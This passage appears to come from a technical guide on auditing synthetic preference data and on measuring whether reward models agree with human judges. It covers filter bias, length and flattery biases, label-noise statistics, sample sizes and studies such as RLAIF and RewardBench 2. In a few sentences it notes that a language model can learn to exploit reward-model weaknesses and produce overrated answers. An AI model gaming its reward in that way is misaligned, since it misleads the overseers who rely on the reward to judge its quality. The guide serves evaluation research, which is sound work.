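A filter may keep fewer pairs from one group because that group's labels are less accurate, so an unequal yield doesn't prove that the filter is biased. In the length example, the filter kept 90% of pairs in which the longer response won and 60% of the rest. A perfect filter would have the same keep rates if 90% of the labels in the first group and 60% in the second were right. If 80% were right in both groups, the difference would be a bias. To tell which is the case, the team needs people to judge samples of the kept and removed pairs without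 seeing the labels. Speakers of the dialect should judge the dialect pairs.

A random sample will usually contain too few pairs from a small group. Of 300 pairs, only about 18 would come from the dialect seeds. With 200 pairs from each group, the difference between 80% and 70% accuracy has a standard error of about four points, which is small enough to be useful. A team that compares 20 groups should expect about one difference to look significant at the 5% level by chance, so it should confirm surprising results on a fresh sample.

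The same table can track three more rates:

- How often the longer, more flattering or more heavily formatted response wins, among pairs that differ on that feature.
- The share of toxic text among chosen and rejected responses.
- The share of harmful rejected responses that the paraphraser refused or softened.

### Remedies and their side effects

If a filter has changed the proportions without good reason, the simplest correction is to divide each pair's weight by its group's keep rate. In the length example, pairs in which the longer response won get a weight of 1/0.9 and the rest get 1/0.6, which brings the share of longer winners back from 69% to 60%. Reweighting removes the amplification but leaves the original bias, and it can't restore dialect that a paraphraser has erased.

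Reducing the original bias requires training pairs with new contrasts. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon. They then had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response and kept the label the same. For example, the hot-wash answer might become a lecture on "thermal mobilisation of anthocyanins", which the model should still reject. They fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs together with ordinary ones. The table shows the change in how often the models disagreed with the human majority.

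| Feature | Change in disagreement, percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Average disagreement between the reward models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench. Disagreement rose for flattery and lists because the extra training corrected biases the models didn't have. Before that training, they already favoured flattery less than people did and lists about as much. A team should therefore compare its model with human choices first and correct only the features on which they differ. Each feature had only 100 human-judged pairs, so changes of three or four points could also be chance.

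The added feature must not make the rejected response better. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses a similar method for training judges, and keeps a pair only after GPT-4o confirms that the chosen response is still preferable. RRM and Crome also weaken shortcuts by adding pairs in which features such as length don't predict which response is preferred.

Trying to remove all preference for length can make a reward model less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports an earlier test of two methods, one that balanced lengths in the data and another that trained a separate score for length. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people may have good reason to prefer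 some long answers, since details and evidence take space. Correcting for one feature can also lead the model to exploit another that often accompanies it, so the team should repeat the whole audit after each correction.

Penalising length during training may achieve little. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), a length penalty shortened the average answer only from 1,709 to 1,689. Keeping the mix of preferred features close to that in the human data worked better. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* uses a method that stops any one component of the reward from dominating. This kept answers at about 1,600 tokens, compared with at least 2,400 for earlier methods.

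It is usually safer not to paraphrase pairs that contain dialect or harmful text. The team can instead give the original pairs more weight or, if the budget allows, pay for new ones. It should leave both responses in a pair unchanged, because rewording only one would mark it with the paraphraser's style.

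## Measuring agreement with human judges

Even if an audit finds that augmentation kept a dataset balanced, the trained model may not agree with people more often. Teams measure agreement in several ways, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### What to measure

Pairwise accuracy on held-out labels from the original annotators measures how well a reward model predicts those people's choices on new prompts, so a model can score higher by copying their mistakes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind HH-RLHF, notes that crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A reward model that learned to favour invented links could score higher on their held-out labels. When the team reviewed its annotators, about 20 had supplied roughly 80% of the data, so a random test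 split would mostly contain labels from people who also labelled the training pairs.

Labels from new annotators show whether the learned preferences extend beyond the original annotators. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired separate annotators who had labelled none of the training data. If augmentation raises accuracy on the original annotators' labels but not on the new annotators', the model has probably learned the original annotators' habits. A team with very few human labels can keep them all for testing. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) does this, and one of its training sets consists of 11,346 synthetic pairs.

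Public benchmarks such as RewardBench let teams compare reward models on the same pairs across many topics. Their labels often mark the correct response, which isn't always the one people prefer.

In a fresh human comparison, people read answers from two trained language models and pick the better one. This measurement comes closest to what users will experience. A language model can learn to write answers that its reward model overrates, and no fixed set of test pairs will contain those answers. However, people have to judge every new model. Detecting a 55% win rate four times out of five takes about 800 comparisons, and detecting a 52% win rate takes about 4,900.

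Many studies report a win rate, which is how often a language-model judge selects the tested model's answers. People may not select the same answers.

### How often people agree with one another

The best-known figure for human agreement is 63%, for HH-RLHF. The original paper reports it as the average agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, though Banerjee and colleagues describe it as agreement between annotators. Two crowdworkers might agree at a different rate, so the 76% limit calculated earlier from this figure is only a rough guide.

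Agreement also varies with the task. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, annotators agreed 67% of the time on the best of three responses, where guessing would give 33%. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people asked to choose the more persuasive of two arguments agreed only 56% of the time.

A simple model converts agreement into label accuracy. Suppose each annotator independently picks the response that most people would prefer with probability q. Two annotators agree when both pick it or both miss it:

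agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If q is 80%, two annotators agree 68% of the time. The last column of the table works backwards from agreement to q.

| Task | People compared | Agreement | Implied label accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF chat | Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 75.5% |
| InstructGPT | Annotators of the training data | 72.6% | 83.6% |
| InstructGPT | New annotators | 77.3% | 86.9% |
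| Persuasive arguments | Study participants | 56% | 67.3% |
| Helpfulness, fixed-budget study | Two of the researchers | 80% | 88.7% |
| Summaries, fixed-budget study | Two of the researchers | 60% | 72.4% |

The model treats every pair as equally difficult, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Some disagreement isn't error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates slips and unclear instructions, which a team can fix, from differences in belief and experience, which it should record. On questions of taste, q measures only how often one person sides with the majority.

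### How noisy labels hide an improvement

Let p be the reward model's true accuracy, meaning how often it picks the response that most people would prefer. The model matches a test label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If labels are right 80% of the time, a rise in true accuracy from 85% to 90% raises measured accuracy from 71% to 74%, and a perfect model would score 80%. When a fraction q of the labels are right, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 2q − 1, which is 0.6 here. At the 75.5% label accuracy implied for HH-RLHF, the measured gain would be about half the true gain.

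The gain can shrink much further if the label errors fall mostly on close pairs. Suppose 60% of test pairs are clear, with 95% of their labels right, and 40% are close, with 57.5% right, so the average is still 80%. The model's five-point improvement then raises measured accuracy by 4.5 points if it comes entirely from clear pairs, but by less than one point if it comes entirely from close pairs. A method such as MARS, which makes the most copies of close pairs, could therefore improve the model on those pairs as intended and barely raise measured accuracy on an ordinary test set.

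### How many test pairs a comparison needs

Two reward models tested on the same pairs will usually make the same choice on most of them. Only the pairs on which they disagree help to show which is better. If d is the share of such pairs and g is the measured gain in accuracy, the number of test pairs needed is roughly:

n = 7.85 × d / g²

The constant gives 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, so a test of this size would detect the gain four times out of five. If the models disagree on 10% of pairs, with the new model right on 6% and the old one on 4%, detecting this two-point gain requires about 2,000 pairs. If they disagreed on 20% of pairs, the same two-point gain would require about 3,900. A one-point gain with 10% disagreement would require about 7,900.

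Label noise further increases the number of pairs needed. If labels are right 80% of the time, a true gain of two points appears as 1.2 points. Detecting that takes about 5,500 pairs, which is more than most seed sets contain.

Judging more pairs can be a better use of money than collecting more votes on each pair, even though extra votes make each label more reliable. With 3,000 votes, a team could have three people judge each of 1,000 pairs or one person judge each of 3,000. A majority of three would be right 90% of the time, so the true two-point gain would appear as 1.6 points, with a standard error of 1.0. With single votes on 3,000 pairs, the gain would appear as only 1.2 points, but the standard error would fall to 0.58. The single votes give the clearer result, though they don't show which pairs people find difficult.

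### A fair comparison

To find out whether augmentation helped, a team needs to train reward models on five versions of the data.

| Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Seed pairs only | Gives the starting point |
| Seed pairs, repeated | Shows the effect of training for longer |
| Augmented pairs, unfiltered | Shows the effect of the new text |
| Augmented pairs, filtered | Shows whether the filter helps |
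| Seed pairs plus new human labels | Shows what the same money would buy |

Every version except the seed-only one should train for the same number of steps. Without a version trained on repeated seed pairs, the team might credit paraphrasing with a gain that came from extra training. The seed-only version is still needed because repetition can make a reward model overfit, and an augmented model could beat an overfitted one without improving on the seed-only version.

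The last version should cost as much as the filtered one. At the prices given earlier, making 9,000 paraphrased pairs and having people check 300 of them costs about as much as 300 new human-labelled pairs. If the new labels help more than the paraphrases, the team should buy labels instead.

Each version needs several training runs, because results change with the random order of the data. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, this variation alone gives the difference between two single runs a standard error of 1.4 points. Averaging five runs of each version reduces that error to 0.6 points, but adding test pairs does not reduce it. The team should also generate new paraphrases for each run, or the result may depend on one lucky batch.

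Resampling can estimate the error from the choice of test prompts. Each repetition draws prompts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test set. It includes every pair for each drawn prompt and recalculates the difference in accuracy, averaged over the training runs. The middle 95% of the differences from 10,000 repetitions gives an interval. Resampling individual pairs instead would treat ten comparisons under one prompt as ten independent tests and usually make the interval too narrow.

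To compare annotation methods in the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three separate subsets, each under different instructions, so that nobody could remember an earlier answer. The researchers first checked that reward models trained on the three subsets performed within 0.6 points of one another.

The team should also choose its main comparison and test set in advance. Five versions give ten pairwise comparisons, or 30 across three test sets, and one or two of those would look significant by chance.

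### Why a judge's win rate isn't human agreement

A judge may favour a model because the judge or a related model generated the training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

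The leakage score measures how far each judge favours its own student. If GPT-4o and Gemini each pick their own student over the other's in 60% of comparisons, the score is 20%. With Mistral-7B as the student, the average score was 24% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The bias was strongest in the smallest students and grew with the share of synthetic data in the training mixture.

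Preference pairs can carry the style of the model that generated them, so a team should choose a judge from a model family that didn't write, label or filter the training data. This removes one source of bias, but the judge's ratings may still differ from people's. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on 75% of 100 samples, while Claude 4 Sonnet matched it on 50%. A majority vote of three judge models reached 69%, less than the best judge alone.

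How closely model judges agree with people depends on the question. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judge models with three people. On cultural questions with checkable answers, the correlation between models and people was 88% as high as the correlation between one person and another. On two subjective measures, it was 58% and 66% as high.

Judges can also look better than they are when researchers compare them with a human majority. Suppose a judge and three people are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Any two of the people agree 68% of the time, but the judge matches the majority of the three 74% of the time, because a majority is more reliable than one person. The judge therefore seems to outperform the people, though it is only as accurate as each of them. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), replacing individual human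 labels with majority votes raised a chance-corrected measure of agreement with language models by 0.08. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns of the same effect in judgements of software text, especially where human raters disagree.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the judge matched the human majority 72% of the time, while individuals agreed with each other 56% of the time. This comparison is unequal because only the judge was compared with a majority. A fairer test removes one person at a time and compares both that person and the judge with the remaining people. On this test, the judge did at least as well as the removed person in 84% of comparisons, so its good result didn't depend only on the unequal comparison.

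Raw agreement can also be high by chance when one side wins most comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues checked their judge against a newer, larger model, and the two models agreed on 84% of helpfulness comparisons. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.44. Two of the researchers agreed with each other slightly less often, at 80%, but had a higher kappa of 0.58.

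### What the augmentation studies measured

Most augmentation studies report results on held-out labels, benchmark scores or judge win rates. In a recent example, *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPS, a method that builds each preference pair around an explicit quality standard. Training on 20,000 CAPS pairs gave better results on four automatic benchmarks than training on 35,000 human-labelled HelpSteer3 pairs. The table lists the main studies by what each used to judge its results.

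| Method or study | Outcome decided by | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| reWordBench | RewardBench labels | Training on originals only | Worse on unaltered pairs, mostly better on altered ones |
| LENS, by Tao and colleagues | Stronger reward model, GPT-4 | Newly sampled responses | Better |
| MARS | Held-out labels, small judge model | Uniform expansion | Slightly better |
| West-of-N | Held-out human labels, preference model | Human pairs only | Better |
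| RMBoost | Held-out labels | Original pairs only | Better |
| RRM | RewardBench, AlpacaEval | Standard reward model | Better on average |
| Crome, by Srivastava and colleagues | Held-out labels, benchmarks | Standard reward model | Slightly worse on held-out labels, better on benchmarks |
| TaP, by Jin and colleagues | GPT-4o | Existing Chinese datasets | Better |
| CAPS, by Wang and colleagues | Automatic benchmarks | Human-labelled pairs | Better |
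| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Benchmarks | Filtering without human guidance | Better |
| Fixed-budget study | Judge model | Human data at the same price | Equal or better |
| PADMÉ | Fresh human votes on pairs | Labels before filtering | More accurate labels, no model trained |
| RLAIF | Fresh human comparisons of models | Human labels on the same pairs | About equal, or better for harmlessness |

Among these studies, only RLAIF had people compare the answers of trained models. People also judged Humpback's answers, but that model was trained on single responses rather than preference pairs.

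### The human evaluation in RLAIF

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested whether judge labels could replace human ones. They used human-labelled pairs from three tasks: Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels that Google's PaLM 2 L gave to the same pairs. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller model, PaLM 2 XS, with reinforcement learning. The models are now old, but the experiment isolates the effect of the labels unusually well.

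Evaluators ranked answers from the two trained models and the starting model. Over the whole study, they judged about 2,000 sets of answers, and three people judged each set. The table shows win rates before and after a statistical adjustment for length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Length-adjusted | Helpful dialogue | Length-adjusted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI labels against starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
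| Human labels against starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

People liked the model trained on AI labels about as much as the one trained on human labels. Adjusting for length removed more than half of each model's lead over the starting model on summaries, because both wrote summaries over 20% longer than the starting model's. For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated each answer separately and judged 88% harmless with AI labels, 76% with human labels and 64% before training.

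A result near 50% doesn't prove that the labels are equally good. If one of these comparisons included 500 sets of answers, its 95% interval would extend about four points either way. Lee and colleagues also used a language model to help choose which version of each trained model to evaluate, and this may have favoured versions that language models rate highly.

Held-out accuracy would have led to a different conclusion. On every task, the reward models trained on AI labels matched human test labels less often than those trained on human labels, with 74.2% against 79.3% for summaries and 67.8% against 76.0% for helpful dialogue. Lee and colleagues point out that the human training labels came from the same source as the test labels. A model trained on them could learn that source's habits, which would raise its test accuracy without improving the answers.

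Two smaller experiments on summaries support the same conclusion. In the first, giving PaLM 2 L a more detailed labelling prompt and having it explain its reasoning raised its agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 78.0%. The reward model trained on these labels was less accurate on held-out pairs (74.2% versus 77.9%), yet people preferred the resulting summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. In the second, labels from PaLM 2 XS matched human labels only 62.7% of the time, but the model trained with them still beat the starting model in 68% of comparisons.

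The test closest to augmentation added AI labels to the human labels for summaries. Training on both gave a 71% win rate against the starting model, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. When people compared summaries from the two trained models directly, they chose the one from the model trained on both kinds of label 48% of the time. The extra labels therefore brought no visible benefit, much like the mixtures in the fixed-budget study. Lee and colleagues suggest training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved model's answers, but they didn't test this.

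### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts a better model

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) checked reward-model tests against human votes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models ranked them. The team used each reward model's rankings to train a separate copy of Llama with DPO, then put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

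Based on their ratings, the best copy would beat the untrained model in about 55% of comparisons. Four copies had slightly lower ratings than the untrained model, although the intervals overlapped. Accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled pairs predicted the ratings better than tests of correctness did, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories was more predictive than its average accuracy, perhaps because a language model can exploit any weakness during training. This is a reason to report accuracy by topic as well as overall.

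Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their tests and the human ratings. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also chose models that already did well on RewardBench, and such a narrow range of scores can distort that benchmark's correlation with the human ratings.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark built mostly from new human-written prompts. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. The researchers also had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions on mathematics, code, general knowledge and other subjects. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

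Reinforcement learning gave less orderly results. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Average after PPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nine from the same lineage, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately poor ones | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
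| Three from a different lineage | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |

Reward models with very low benchmark scores did badly, but above a score of about 50, higher scores made no visible difference. The highest average, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The highest-scoring reward models barely improved the language model because they had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tülu model. Other benchmarks, including the original RewardBench, showed the same pattern.

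A team comparing the five versions of the training data should therefore train a separate reward model on each, starting from the same checkpoint, preferably one related to the language model it will train. Generated prompts should also resemble those used in reinforcement learning, although the evidence for this comes from only two reward models trained on one dataset. A higher benchmark score is better evidence that a reward model will choose well among finished responses than that it will work well in reinforcement learning. This study used automatic tests to score even those choices, so the 0.87 correlation doesn't measure human preference.

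Later work has also found that reward models with similar scores can have very different effects in training. *R-Align* (2026) used two reward models with comparable benchmark accuracy to train Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model kept improving in one and deteriorated sharply in the other. In the Nemotron-Cascade project, Wang and colleagues found that a higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to better answers. Their 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to push the language model towards longer answers, while the 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable.

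Better benchmarks may make reward-model accuracy a better predictor of the quality of trained models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a much higher correlation with that quality than other benchmarks. A team working with general preferences can use accuracy to discard clearly worse versions of its data, then train language models on the two or three that remain and have people compare the models' answers.
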